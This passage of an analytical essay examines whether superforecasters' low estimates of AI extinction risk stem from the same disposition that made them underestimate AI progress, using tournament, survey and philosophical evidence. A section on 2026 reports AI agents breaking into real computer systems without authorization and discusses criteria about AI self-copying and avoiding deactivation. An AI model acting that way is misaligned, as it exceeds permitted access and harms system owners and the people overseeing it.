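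They should have stood out only a little. With an observed correlation of 0.20, someone two standard deviations above average on extinction risk would be, on average, just 0.4 standard deviations above average on the AI questions, and about a third of all participants would be higher than that. The finding counts against a link so tight that the two judgments are almost the same, but not against a moderate shared disposition. It also concerns the people with the highest extinction estimates, while the question here is mostly about those with the lowest.

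### Question wording and the habit of writing small numbers

People's extinction estimates depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. The public's median for human extinction by 2100 fell from 5% to about one in 15 million when FRI asked for odds instead of percentages. FRI also changed the examples, so the comparison can't show whether the format or the examples mattered more.

A shift like this wouldn't affect the signed-error test if it moved everyone equally, since the test depends only on who is higher than whom. But people may translate the same belief into different numbers. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that some people want to say extinction from AI is possible but extremely unlikely, and attach wildly different figures to this opinion. To that reader, 0.1% felt low and "one in a thousand" felt high, although they are equal.

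If this is common even among forecasters, a reliability of 0.8 for extinction estimates is too high. Lowering it to 0.5 would reduce the expected correlation to 0.16 and raise the number of people needed to about 300. FRI could measure the reliability by asking the same people the same question a month apart, once in percentages and once in odds.

A habit of writing small numbers can also make the two judgments correlate when they are otherwise unrelated. An analyst can avoid much of this problem by using only the AI progress questions that people answered with a test score or a dollar figure, rather than a probability. If the correlation disappears without the probability questions, it probably came from how people write numbers.

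### Predicting what other people think

Before the XPT, Karger and colleagues proposed scoring people on how well they predict one another's forecasts, to measure judgment on questions whose answers can't be checked for decades. The XPT participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower risk estimates, which can look like evidence that people with good judgment see less danger.

If the score counts percentage points, people with very low estimates may look like excellent judges of others without knowing anything about them. People often assume that others think roughly as they do, and a forecaster who does this will predict the group well only if their own view is close to the group's. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Someone whose own estimate is 10%, and who guesses that the typical superforecaster agrees, misses by 9.62 percentage points. Someone whose estimate is 0.001%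 and who guesses the same way misses by only 0.379 points.

Scoring by ratios would reverse the order, because the worried forecaster's guess is too high by a factor of 26 and the unworried forecaster's is too low by a factor of 380. So the link between predicting others well and giving low risk estimates could depend partly on the scoring rule.

Some evidence suggests that people did project their own views. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range AI risk forecasts would be. Another possible explanation is that these participants expected their arguments to persuade more people than they did.

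For this reason, the signed-error test shouldn't control for skill at predicting others. That skill score may partly measure the extinction estimate itself, in which case controlling for it would remove some of the variation the test is meant to explain.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers have far more respondents than any forecasting tournament. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 1,714 of them answered a question about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. With that many answers, the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.05, small enough to detect even the weak disposition in the table above.

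The survey's main results don't show whether the two judgments vary together, because they report timelines and risk separately. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of such machines by 2047. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause something as bad as human extinction. As a group, the researchers expected powerful AI earlier than the XPT's superforecasters did and seemed more worried. But this again compares two groups, and the two studies asked different questions. A useful analysis would check whether, among respondents who answered questions on both timelines and risk, those who gave earlier dates also gave higher chances of disaster.

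That analysis would have to account for large wording effects. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the chance that machines would reach the milestone by certain years, and the other half for the year in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group's answers put the 50% point 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the difference comes from the wording rather than the people.

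The noise from mixing the two versions would only slightly weaken the correlation between dates and risk. If respondents' dates typically differ from the average by a factor of 2.5 in either direction, the correlation would fall by about 6%. An analyst could remove this effect by comparing people who saw the same version.

More troubling, the 50% date moved from 2047 to 2116 when the survey asked about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks. Grace and colleagues note that the two questions seem to describe nearly the same thing. If an expert's date can move by almost 70 years with this change in wording, a single answer is a poor measure of how fast that person expects AI to improve. Averaging several answers would be better, and the dates each respondent gave for four narrower tasks could help.

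Differences in background could also produce a misleading correlation. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. If they also worried more or less about AI for reasons unrelated to timing, timelines and risk estimates would be correlated across the whole sample but not within each region.

Enthusiasm for AI could hide a real link between the two judgments. An enthusiast might expect rapid progress and dismiss the dangers, while someone who assumes by default that things change slowly would expect slow progress and little danger. In a sample with many people of both kinds, these patterns could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero, even if both dispositions were strong. About 68% of the researchers thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, so there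 may have been many enthusiasts. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, which suggests that many of them weren't dismissing the danger.

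## Watching what happens to risk estimates when capability forecasts change

AI improved so quickly after 2022 that forecasters had to revise their capability forecasts. These revisions offer another way to test why superforecasters gave low forecasts of AI progress and low estimates of extinction risk. If the low capability forecasts caused the low extinction estimates, the extinction estimates should have risen when the capability forecasts did. They could have stayed the same if they were low because of a general disposition or for separate reasons.

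A flat estimate therefore counts against a chain, but we need other evidence to tell a shared disposition from separate reasons.

### How large a change to expect

Even if low forecasts of AI progress cause low risk estimates, expecting faster progress might raise those estimates only slightly. In the XPT, the median superforecaster expected advanced AI in 2060, and the median estimates of AI extinction risk were 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. That is an increase of 0.35 percentage points in 50 years, or 0.007 points a year. If someone with these views decided that advanced AI would arrive 13 years sooner and changed nothing else, every danger would also arrive 13 years sooner, so their new estimate for 2100 would be their old one for 2113. If the risk kept growing at the same rate after 2100, that would be about 0.47% (0.38 + 13 × 0.007).

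The median of a few dozen forecasters could easily move that much by chance. A shorter deadline makes a better test, because the new estimate for 2050 would equal the old estimate for 2063, about 0.12%, which is four times the old 2050 estimate of 0.03%.

If extinction estimates don't change, later forecasts of AI progress can help explain why. Someone with a slow-change prior may accept the latest scores but expect progress to slow from there, so their next forecast will also be too low. If they instead had a wrong belief about language models, their forecasts should stop being consistently too low once they drop it.

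Changes in people's forecasts on other subjects can help too. If surprises in AI weaken a person's slow-change prior, their forecasts for other technologies and other catastrophes should rise a little, whereas dropping a wrong belief about language models shouldn't have that effect. Someone who thinks it is nearly impossible to kill everyone should respond to news about weapons, regardless of how AI scores on math tests. The skeptics in FRI's 2023 study fit this last description to some extent, since one of the questions that mattered most to them was whether top superforecasters would come to expect a technology capable of causing human extinction by 2100.

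### The revisions of April and May 2023

Over the two months of the 2023 study, the skeptics' median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The skeptics' median doesn't show that individual estimates changed in both directions. Five of the 11 skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, one made no change and one only corrected a typo. Their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, mostly because the skeptic with the highest estimate lowered it. Rosenberg and colleagues published each person's reasons.

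| Skeptic's estimate, before and after | Reason for the change |
|---|---|
| 3% to 2% | Expected AI to stagnate as regulation restricted open-source work |
| 1.5% to 1% | Wanted the estimate to match their answer to another question |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | Saw danger in the period when AI is taking over control from humans, and thought AI might not care about people at all |
| 0.2% to 0.1% | Had been adding a margin for uncertainty |
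| 0.1% to 0.12% | Thought superintelligence was more possible, and that people might find AI too useful to restrict |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | Reread the definition of existential catastrophe, and learned how worried some AI developers were |
| 0.1% to 0.02% | Gave no reason for going lower, then doubled the estimate because most other people's were higher |
| 0.05% to 0.07% | Thought AI was advancing faster than efforts to handle it responsibly |
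| 0.000001% to 0.0001% | Expected future events to push the estimate up |

Some of these people changed their risk estimates because their expectations about AI progress had changed. The skeptic who went from 0.1% to 0.12% still thought current models were very far from the kind of general intelligence that could threaten humanity, but had become less sure how fast AI would develop. The one who went from 3% to 2% cited slower progress. But most of the nine gave reasons that had little to do with how fast AI was improving.

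The last skeptic in the table started with an estimate of one in 100 million, but noticed about a 50% chance of changing it within seven years, almost certainly upward. A current forecast should equal the average of the forecasts you might later hold, so the skeptic raised the estimate tenfold. The skeptic later raised it tenfold again, but admitted there was very little logic behind the second change.

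The skeptics' other answers help explain why progress in AI changed their risk estimates so little. They thought it 70% likely that AI would reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2030, and the median skeptic's risk estimate was the same whether or not that happened. When FRI asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, their median answer was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. If you expect centuries to pass between capable AI and AI that runs the world, getting capable AI ten years early makes little difference to your estimate of the risk this century.

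In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. The group already expected powerful AI, so GPT-4 gave them little reason to raise their estimates. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said they had lowered theirs because governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected. Another had come to think that AI might take over without wiping people out.

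Similar news moved people's estimates in opposite directions. The skeptic who went from 0.1% to 0.2% was influenced by the worries of people who had helped develop AI, such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The concerned participant who went down to 30% said that a public statement about the risk by leading figures in AI made a coordinated slowdown seem more likely.

The study has a serious weakness as a test of a chain because participants made their first forecasts after GPT-4 came out, and those forecasts may already have included their reaction to it. All 11 skeptics had put AI extinction below 1% in the XPT, yet two of them started the 2023 study at 3% and 1.5%. GPT-4 may have worried them, or the broader definition of existential catastrophe may have raised their estimates.

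### How forecasts of AI changed by 2026

In 2025, FRI started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project that regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters about the future of AI. Its panelists don't expect superintelligence soon. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panelists' forecasts fall far short of what AI company leaders have warned about.

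The best evidence of changing views comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), because it compares answers from the same people. Panelists predicted how important AI will be by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. They used the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which puts technologies of the decade, such as credit cards, at level 7, technologies of the century, such as electricity, at level 8, and agriculture at level 9.

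Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters moved almost twice as far and closed about half of the gap between the groups. In 2025, they most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely level, and nine months later "technology of the century". Most participants changed their answers by one level or less, while about 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

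This scale measures AI's effect on society, which a slow-change prior should make people doubt. If the superforecasters have such a prior, recent events have partly overcome it. If their extinction estimates turn out not to have moved as well, that would be evidence that those estimates rest on separate reasons rather than on the prior.

The superforecasters also no longer predict slower progress than the experts on every question about AI. METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, measures the length of the software tasks a system can complete by how long a human expert would need to do them. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

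Both groups may have underestimated progress on the same benchmark again. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the best system could handle tasks of 1.5 hours. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year, and experts expected 3.4. On May 8, METR added a new model that could handle tasks of 3.1 hours. The record had just doubled, and it would have to rise by only 13% in the remaining eight months or so to reach 3.5 hours. The medians will probably prove too low, which is what we would expect if both groups had a slow-change prior, but this is only one question.

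Higher forecasts of AI's importance don't seem to have made the superforecasters pessimistic. About 70% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of the experts and 42% of the public. We can't infer their estimates of extinction risk from this, because someone who expects a positive effect can still see a small chance of catastrophe.

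### Comparing the dates with those from 2022

The 2026 survey also asked when AGI will arrive, using a demanding definition. The system must be commercially available, cost no more than five times as much as human labor, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median superforecaster and the median expert both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

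| | XPT, 2022 | LEAP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median date | 2060 for advanced AI | 2047 for AGI, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Experts' median date | 2046 for advanced AI | 2050 for AGI, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Chance of AGI by 2030 | 1% from superforecasters, 9% from experts | No median published |
| Who decides whether AGI exists | Nick Bostrom | A majority of the panel |

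In 2022, the superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts did. In 2026, they expected AGI three years earlier than the experts did. The superforecasters' date appears to have moved 13 years earlier, and the experts' date four years later.

Part of that apparent change arises because the 2026 question asked for the median date only in futures where AGI arrives before 2100. With an 80% chance of that happening, the superforecasters' median of 2047 implies about a 40% overall chance of AGI by that year (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. For the experts, who gave a conditional chance of 75% by 2065, that happens around 2057. The superforecasters' overall median must be later than 2047, so their forecast may have moved earlier by much less than 13 years.

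The experts probably didn't become more cautious either. The XPT's AI specialists and LEAP's experts are different people, and many of the XPT's experts had connections to effective altruism. LEAP includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower progress than AI specialists do. The two definitions also differ, and small changes in wording can shift forecasters' dates by decades.

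The forecasts for 2030 are even harder to compare. Bostrom might accept a looser definition of AGI than a whole panel would, and the 2022 question remains open until 2030. LEAP's experts gave AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), so the probability they would give for 2030 could well be below the 9% that experts gave in 2022. A lower figure wouldn't necessarily mean anyone had become more skeptical, because LEAP's definition is so strict.

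Both AGI questions ask people to predict someone else's opinion, which can be confusing. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* found an error in how it presented a question of this kind, and the institute corrected its report. The evidence that superforecasters raised their expectations of AI is therefore much stronger in the comparison of the same people's answers in 2025 and 2026 than in the comparison with 2022.

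### Later estimates of catastrophe

To complete the test, we need risk estimates made after the superforecasters raised their capability forecasts. We have such estimates for catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents a later LEAP survey that asked experts, superforecasters and the public how likely AI is to directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population.

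In the XPT, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. If they expected every danger 13 years sooner, these estimates would rise to about 1.1% and 2.5%. A much larger rise would suggest that something besides their timelines had changed, perhaps that they now thought powerful AI was more dangerous or more likely to arrive. But the word "directly" in the new question might exclude some disasters that people counted in 2022, such as a war that AI helped to start, which would lower the new estimates even if nobody's view of the danger had changed.

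FRI's summary of the survey lists catastrophe, smaller disasters, cybercrime and threats to democracy, but not human extinction. Nobody seems to have published new superforecaster answers to the XPT's extinction question since the 2023 study, so we don't know whether superforecasters' 0.38% estimate has changed along with their expectations of AI.

In the 2023 study, the skeptics gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity by 2100. That is ten times their initial estimate for existential catastrophe, but the two estimates cover different outcomes, so the new one is an imperfect substitute for an updated estimate of existential catastrophe.

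### The skeptics' triggers and the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks with little supervision) entered several organizations' real computer systems without authorization, some during tests of their hacking skills. These incidents are closer than any test score to the real-world evidence the skeptics had asked for.

In 2023, the participants wrote down which events they thought might matter. The table lists three that would have alarmed the skeptics and a fourth, the shutdown, that was among the most informative for them.

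| Event by 2030 | Skeptics' median probability | What the wording requires | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 1% | METR or a similar project concludes that leading models can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment | The project that tests the models, or a panel of experts if projects disagree |
| Escalating disasters | 0.25% | AI kills 10,000 people or does $1 billion of damage within three days, and a disaster ten times as large follows within three years | A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers |
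| Election interference | 0.3% | AI changes or heavily influences a democratic election, intentionally and without human direction | Nobody named |
| Shutdown after power-seeking | 5% | Developers try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $10 million to develop, after it seeks power in one of several listed ways | Nobody named |

The incidents come closest to meeting the conditions of the shutdown question, because the question's list of power-seeking behavior includes autonomous hacking. But an agent that was told to attack a practice target and then broke into a real system was partly following instructions, so people could disagree about whether it acted autonomously. The question also requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the AI system itself, and stopping one group of agents or pausing further training might not count. The wording doesn't settle these points,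 and the question has no named judges.

Breaking into a computer system isn't enough to meet the requirements of the other three questions. It might help an AI to acquire resources, but the METR question also requires that the AI can copy itself and avoid deactivation. That question stays open until METR or a similar project concludes that an AI has all three abilities, or until the end of 2030. For the disaster question, a fall in a company's share price after a break-in doesn't count as damage.

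The skeptics might have disagreed about what the incidents mean. One of them, called Blake in the study, gave the METR question a 15% chance partly because testers could push a model into behavior it wouldn't show on its own. Blake thought a model was far less likely to behave this way unprompted in the real world, so an unprompted incident should have surprised Blake more than a test result. Another skeptic, James, expected that even a positive finding from METR would lead people to strengthen safeguards.

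Asking these 11 people again would help show why their estimates are low. The median skeptic had said that a positive finding from METR would raise their estimate to about 1%, while higher capability alone would hardly change it. If the incidents raised their estimates after years of better test scores had not, distrust of theory would look like an important cause of their low estimates. If the incidents had no effect, the skeptics might have other reasons, or might think a break-in too minor to count.

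### Other changes that affect the estimates

As AI improved after 2022, governments also began to regulate it, and researchers learned more about how to test it and make it safe. Regulation and safety research could lower risk estimates while better AI raised them, so the estimates might stay flat overall even if capability forecasts influence them.

Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster gave powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and a 0.76% chance of causing extinction if it did, for a total extinction risk of 0.38%. By 2026, the forecaster gives it an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, but new laws and safety research have lowered the chance that it would then cause extinction to 0.475%, so the total is still 0.38%. Someone who saw only the totals would think the forecaster's view of AI progress had no effect on their estimate of extinction risk.

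An event that makes one forecaster more worried may reassure another. Some concerned participants in 2023 said they would worry less if METR found dangerous capabilities by 2030, because it would mean testers could find problems in time.

The passing of time should have very little effect on risk estimates. In 2022, the superforecasters put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, so humanity's survival to 2026 gives them almost no reason to lower their estimate for 2100. Changes in who answers the questions matter more, because people who stay on a panel for years may follow AI more closely than those who leave, and may also influence one another.

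The best way to deal with these problems is to ask the same people repeatedly how likely powerful AI is to arrive and how great the risk would be if it did. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a small step in this direction. METR and FRI asked ten superforecasters and eight experts what would happen to society in several scenarios in which AI progress speeds up. If the same 18 people answered again after more AI progress, a change in their answers about a given scenario would show that they had changed their minds about its consequences, not just its likelihood.

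## Working out how far a shared error would carry over

If one disposition lowered both the superforecasters' forecasts of AI progress and their estimates of extinction risk, we would have a reason to reconsider their 0.38% figure. We would still have to work out whether the disposition misleads people about extinction and, if it does, how far to move the figure.

### Carrying the AI error over in odds

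One way to estimate the effect is to use the domain experts' forecasts as a benchmark. On the four AI results, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% and the experts gave 24.6%. If a shared disposition lowered the superforecasters' extinction estimate as much as it lowered their AI forecasts, the same adjustment should correct both.

For small probabilities, correcting the odds works better than adding percentage points. Adding the difference of 14.9 percentage points to 0.38% would give about 15%, five times the experts' own estimate. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, evidence of a given strength multiplies the odds by the same number wherever they started.

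The superforecasters' 9.7% corresponds to odds of 0.107 (0.097 ÷ 0.903), and the experts' 24.6% to odds of 0.326 (0.246 ÷ 0.754), so the experts' odds were about 3.04 times as high. An extinction estimate of 0.38% corresponds to odds of 0.00381. Multiplying these odds by 3.04 gives 0.0116, or a probability of about 1.15%.

Multiplying the superforecasters' odds of extinction by 3.04, the full correction, still leaves them below the experts' 3%, because the experts' odds were 8.1 times the superforecasters' original odds. On a log-odds scale, where equal ratios are equal distances, the full correction closes about 53% of the gap (ln 3.04 ÷ ln 8.1). If only half of the shift on that scale carries over, the multiplier is the square root of 3.04, or about 1.74.

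| Share of the shift that carries over | Multiplier for the odds | Extinction estimate | Share of the gap to 3% that it closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.38% | 0% |
| Half | 1.74 | 0.66% | 27% |
| All | 3.04 | 1.15% | 53% |

Using any one of the four results instead of the average would give a similar answer. The estimate would range from 1.0% with the smallest multiplier (2.7, for MATH) to 1.6% with the largest (4.3, for MMLU).

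### Where the calculation could go wrong

The experts also underestimated AI progress, so an extinction estimate that matches theirs could still be wrong. If the four results had a 50% chance in 2022, the superforecasters' odds were too low by a factor of 9.3, and applying the full correction to their extinction estimate would raise it to 3.4%. The same reasoning would raise the experts' estimate from 3% to 8.7%. Nobody knows what the right probability for the four results was, and four closely related outcomes can't establish it. Treating the results as certain because they happened would make the correction factor infinite.

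The calculation also assumes that a disposition shifts benchmark forecasts and extinction estimates equally. Some of the gap on the AI results probably came from the experts' better knowledge of the field, and that part needn't carry over to the extinction estimates. But recent test scores limited how far a disposition could shift a benchmark forecast, and nothing comparable limited the extinction estimates. The true shift could therefore be smaller or larger than the "full" one.

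The calculation also mixes an average over four questions (9.7%) with a median of individual answers (0.38%). It depends on the assumption that the people who gave the lowest AI forecasts also gave the lowest extinction estimates, which may not be true. A signed-error test within each group could measure whether they did.

The two kinds of question also have little in common. Karger and colleagues wrote before the tournament that existential risk has "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes", meaning it's hard to find short-run questions whose answers indicate much about the distant future. Math and reading scores may be poor proxies. Peter McCluskey, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thought much of the tournament's disagreement was about whether such scores reflected narrow optimization or more general intelligence. For someone who thinks they reflect narrow optimization, even a large error in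 forecasting MATH scores has little bearing on extinction risk.

A survey FRI ran after the tournament provides a rough check. When the superforecasters were asked to suppose that AGI arrives by 2070, their median estimate of the risk of AI extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%. The fully corrected estimate of 1.15% is slightly higher than that. To justify a number much above 1%, one would have to argue that the superforecasters were also wrong about what happens after AGI arrives, or that it will arrive so much earlier than 2070 that the risk is much greater.

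Scott Alexander tried a similar calculation in 2023, using the forecasting site Metaculus. Its users had raised their estimate of AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% since the summer of 2022. Alexander suggested that if the superforecasters raised theirs by the same factor, it would reach about 5%. Multiplying their extinction estimate by that factor of 2.5 gives 0.95%. The agreement with the other figures near 1% is partly luck, since the factor by which one group revised its estimates may not fit another group.

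### When the origin of a belief counts against it

A debunking argument undermines a belief by pointing to its causes. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane (2011) divides such an argument into two premises. The causal premise is that some process explains why a person holds a belief. The epistemic premise is that this process is "off track", meaning it doesn't follow the truth. If both hold, the belief is unjustified, as it would be if the person had chosen it by flipping a coin.

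A belief can have irrelevant causes and still be justified. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have arrived at relativity if he had been a more talented musician, and this is no objection to relativity. A debunking argument must show that a process that doesn't track the truth explains the belief fully, leaving no role for any process that does. Even then, the argument shows only that the person isn't justified in holding the belief, which could still be true.

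Independent evidence can also justify a belief that has a bad origin. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) discusses the argument that smoking bans are wrong because Nazi Germany had one. The argument fails because we have overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful, and we would have found it without the Nazis. Similarly, the difficulty of reaching people on remote islands doesn't depend on why a superforecaster thought of it.

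But a disposition can also affect which reasons people find and accept. Kahane distinguishes between people who start with a biased belief and then find good reasons for it, and people whose bias also produces the reasons. A forecaster with a slow-change prior might look hard for obstacles to extinction and give little thought to how an AI could overcome them. The obstacles would be real, but the forecaster would be too confident in them.

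*Debunking Debunking* (Bourget and Mendelovici, 2023) proposes a test that uses probabilities instead of causes. A justification fails when you learn that it is no more likely to hold if the belief is true than if it is false. In one of the paper's examples, Carlos concludes that Bob is a good student because Bob got an A in Alice's class. Carlos then learns that Alice gives everyone an A. Bob may still be a good student, but his grade is no longer evidence of it.

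Bourget and Mendelovici think debunking comes in degrees, which fits the superforecasters' case. In an invented example, suppose a reader thinks AI is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Good forecasters would call the risk low 20% of the time if AI is dangerous and 80% of the time if it is safe. If they call it low, the reader should lower the probability of danger from 50% to 20%. Now suppose a slow-change prior makes the forecasters call the risk low 60% of the time if AI is dangerous and 90% of the time if it is safe. The reader should then lower the probability only to 40% (0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.9)). If the forecasters would call the risk low 95% of the time either way, the reader should stay at 50%.

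In this example, the reader never goes above 50%. Learning that the forecasters are biased removes a reason for thinking the risk is low without adding one for thinking it is high. Giving the superforecasters less weight is therefore different from correcting their figure. Averaging the superforecasters' and experts' log-odds equally gives an extinction estimate of about 1.1%. Applying the full correction to the superforecasters' figure raises the average to 1.9%. Ignoring the superforecasters leaves the experts' 3%, which is no more reliable than before.

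A critic also has to show what caused the low estimate. Egeland (2022) argues in *The epistemology of debunking argumentation* that debunking arguments generally have a valid form, and that their success depends on the particular explanation of the belief. A prior that favors slow change is a plausible explanation of the superforecasters' low estimate, but nobody has measured how much of the estimate it accounts for.

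### The same disposition on different questions

Assuming that things change slowly can lead people to underestimate a fast-moving technology but still help them forecast rare disasters. For example, applying the full correction to the superforecasters' 1.5% forecast of a deadly nuclear attack by 2024 would have raised it to 4.4%, making it less accurate because no such attack happened.

We can't conclude from a single non-event that 1.5% was a better estimate than 4.4%. But the superforecasters also expected less change than the experts on climate technology, and moving towards the experts would again have made them less accurate. The correction makes them more accurate on the four AI results but less accurate on these other subjects, so it doesn't work in general.

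How much of the shift to apply to AI extinction depends partly on which of these questions extinction resembles. Like the benchmark questions, it involves AI, but it would also be an unprecedented disaster, like a nuclear war that kills billions. Someone who thinks the main uncertainty is how powerful AI will become should apply more of the shift than someone who thinks it is whether anything could kill nearly everyone.

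### The case for discounting the superforecasters

The strongest published case combines two points. The superforecasters' AI forecasts turned out to be wrong, and *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* suggests that doubts about progress supported their low risk estimates. If so, those estimates have lost part of their support.

The superforecasters' proven skill also may not extend to 2100. Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask?*, cites a literature review by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, which found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones. He also cites an analysis in which Metaculus predictions were less accurate the further away the outcome was. Dickens usually accepts Metaculus forecasts on subjects where he has no strong view, but he didn't change his estimate of AI risk after reading the XPT.

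Together, these points leave little reason to give the superforecasters' 0.38% special weight. *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues instead that everyone should move their estimates towards the superforecasters', because superforecasters clearly beat domain experts in Tetlock's earlier research. The XPT has weakened that argument, because its experts have so far been about as accurate as its superforecasters.

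Dickens also gives a weaker reason for keeping his own estimate. He assumes that people with very low estimates don't understand the problem of aligning AI, though he marks this assumption "(biased?)". Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, explains that this kind of reasoning can go wrong because if you infer that people are biased just because they disagree with a view you think is right, you can dismiss anyone, including people who know more than you do.

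Ballantyne considers a better method, which starts from a factor known to distort judgment. For example, you can discount a man's praise for a performer at a music contest if you learn that he is the performer's father. But the discount also depends on whether anything counteracts the bias. The father might be a professional contest judge trained to avoid favoritism. Superforecasters have long practice in checking their judgments against results, which could counteract a slow-change prior. That practice evidently didn't counteract it for the AI benchmarks, and superforecasters have never had feedback on forecasts of extinction.

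### The strongest reply

Alexander gave the best reply in 2023, after GPT-4 had made the tournament's AI forecasts look dated. He argued that the main news since 2022 was that AI might arrive sooner. Most participants had already expected AGI by 2100 and disagreed mainly about whether it would then cause a catastrophe. Earlier arrival could leave less time to make AI safe, but Alexander doubted that people with estimates around 0.4% were thinking in those terms. He concluded that recent events should change their estimates only a little.

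Alexander had put the risk of AI extinction at 33%, so he had no obvious motive to defend a low number. His rough guesses also support his conclusion. He thought the XPT's forecasters would give AGI about an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, and superintelligence about a 50% chance if AGI arrived. Together, those guesses give superintelligence a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5). If only superintelligence could kill everyone, being certain that it would arrive would multiply an extinction estimate of 0.38% by 2.5, to 0.95%.

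Alexander's argument is a strong reply to the claim that low capability forecasts caused the low extinction estimate. It is weaker against a common cause, because a prior that favors slow change could also have lowered the superforecasters' estimate of the risk after AGI arrives, even though they already expected AGI. The argument limits how much they should revise their extinction estimate in response to faster progress, but not how much they should revise it if they come to distrust their prior.

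### Applying the argument to concerned forecasters

High forecasts of AI progress and high extinction estimates could also share a cause. In 2022, someone who readily trusts theoretical arguments might have accepted both that larger models would keep improving and that a superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity. Events have supported the claim about progress, but the claim about extinction depends on further premises, such as that AI systems will have dangerous goals and that people will fail to stop them.

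Faster progress can raise a concerned forecaster's estimate of extinction risk only by a limited amount, even if they predicted that progress. Suppose someone put the risk of extinction at 25%, thought extinction required rapid progress, and gave such progress an 80% chance. Once rapid progress is certain, their estimate should rise only to about 31% (0.25 ÷ 0.8), because most of their uncertainty was about whether rapid progress would lead to extinction.

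Predicting the gold medal may be evidence that someone understands AI, and people who understand AI may be more likely to judge its dangers well, but it doesn't follow that the prediction is evidence that the person's risk estimate is right. Bourget and Mendelovici describe a case in which a similar inference fails. Ariadne learns that Vera got an A+ in Fred's class, and infers that Vera is a good student and so that a graduate program will accept her. Then Ariadne learns that Fred helps decide admissions and tends to block his best students. The grade is still evidence that Vera is good, and good students are still more likely to get in, but the grade is no longer evidence that Vera will get in.

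Similarly, the people who expected rapid AI progress may have done so because they expect dramatic change in general. If so, their success at forecasting benchmarks would be poor evidence about their judgment of disasters. The domain experts overestimated direct air capture by even more than the superforecasters did, which is slight evidence of such a tendency.

Social selection could also produce high estimates. The XPT's experts were much more likely than its superforecasters to have links to effective altruism. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that the experts who joined and stayed may also have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including arguments for extinction, because forecasting tournaments are a normal activity for superforecasters but a strange one for most experts. The reader proposed recruiting academics from unrelated fields for comparison.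 A participant in the same discussion thought experts were biased toward overrating the risks and superforecasters toward underrating them.

Another reader noted that Samotsvety, a forecasting group with an excellent record, and Metaculus both put AI risk above the average superforecaster's figure, which counts against the idea that skilled forecasters always give low estimates. But the reader warned that the sample was tiny and confounded by community ties. The reader also admitted to having a high estimate, which might have made these examples easier to notice.

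Ballantyne argues that people are bad at detecting such effects in themselves. They judge other people's bias by behavior but look for their own by introspection, which can't detect most biases. He compares this to a pilot at high altitude whose brain may be short of oxygen. Her fuel calculations will feel correct even if they are wrong, so she needs an oxygen detector rather than to recheck her arithmetic. A factor that discredits an opponent also discredits you if it applies to you. For forecasters, the nearest thing to an oxygen detector is probably a record of their signed errors on many subjects.

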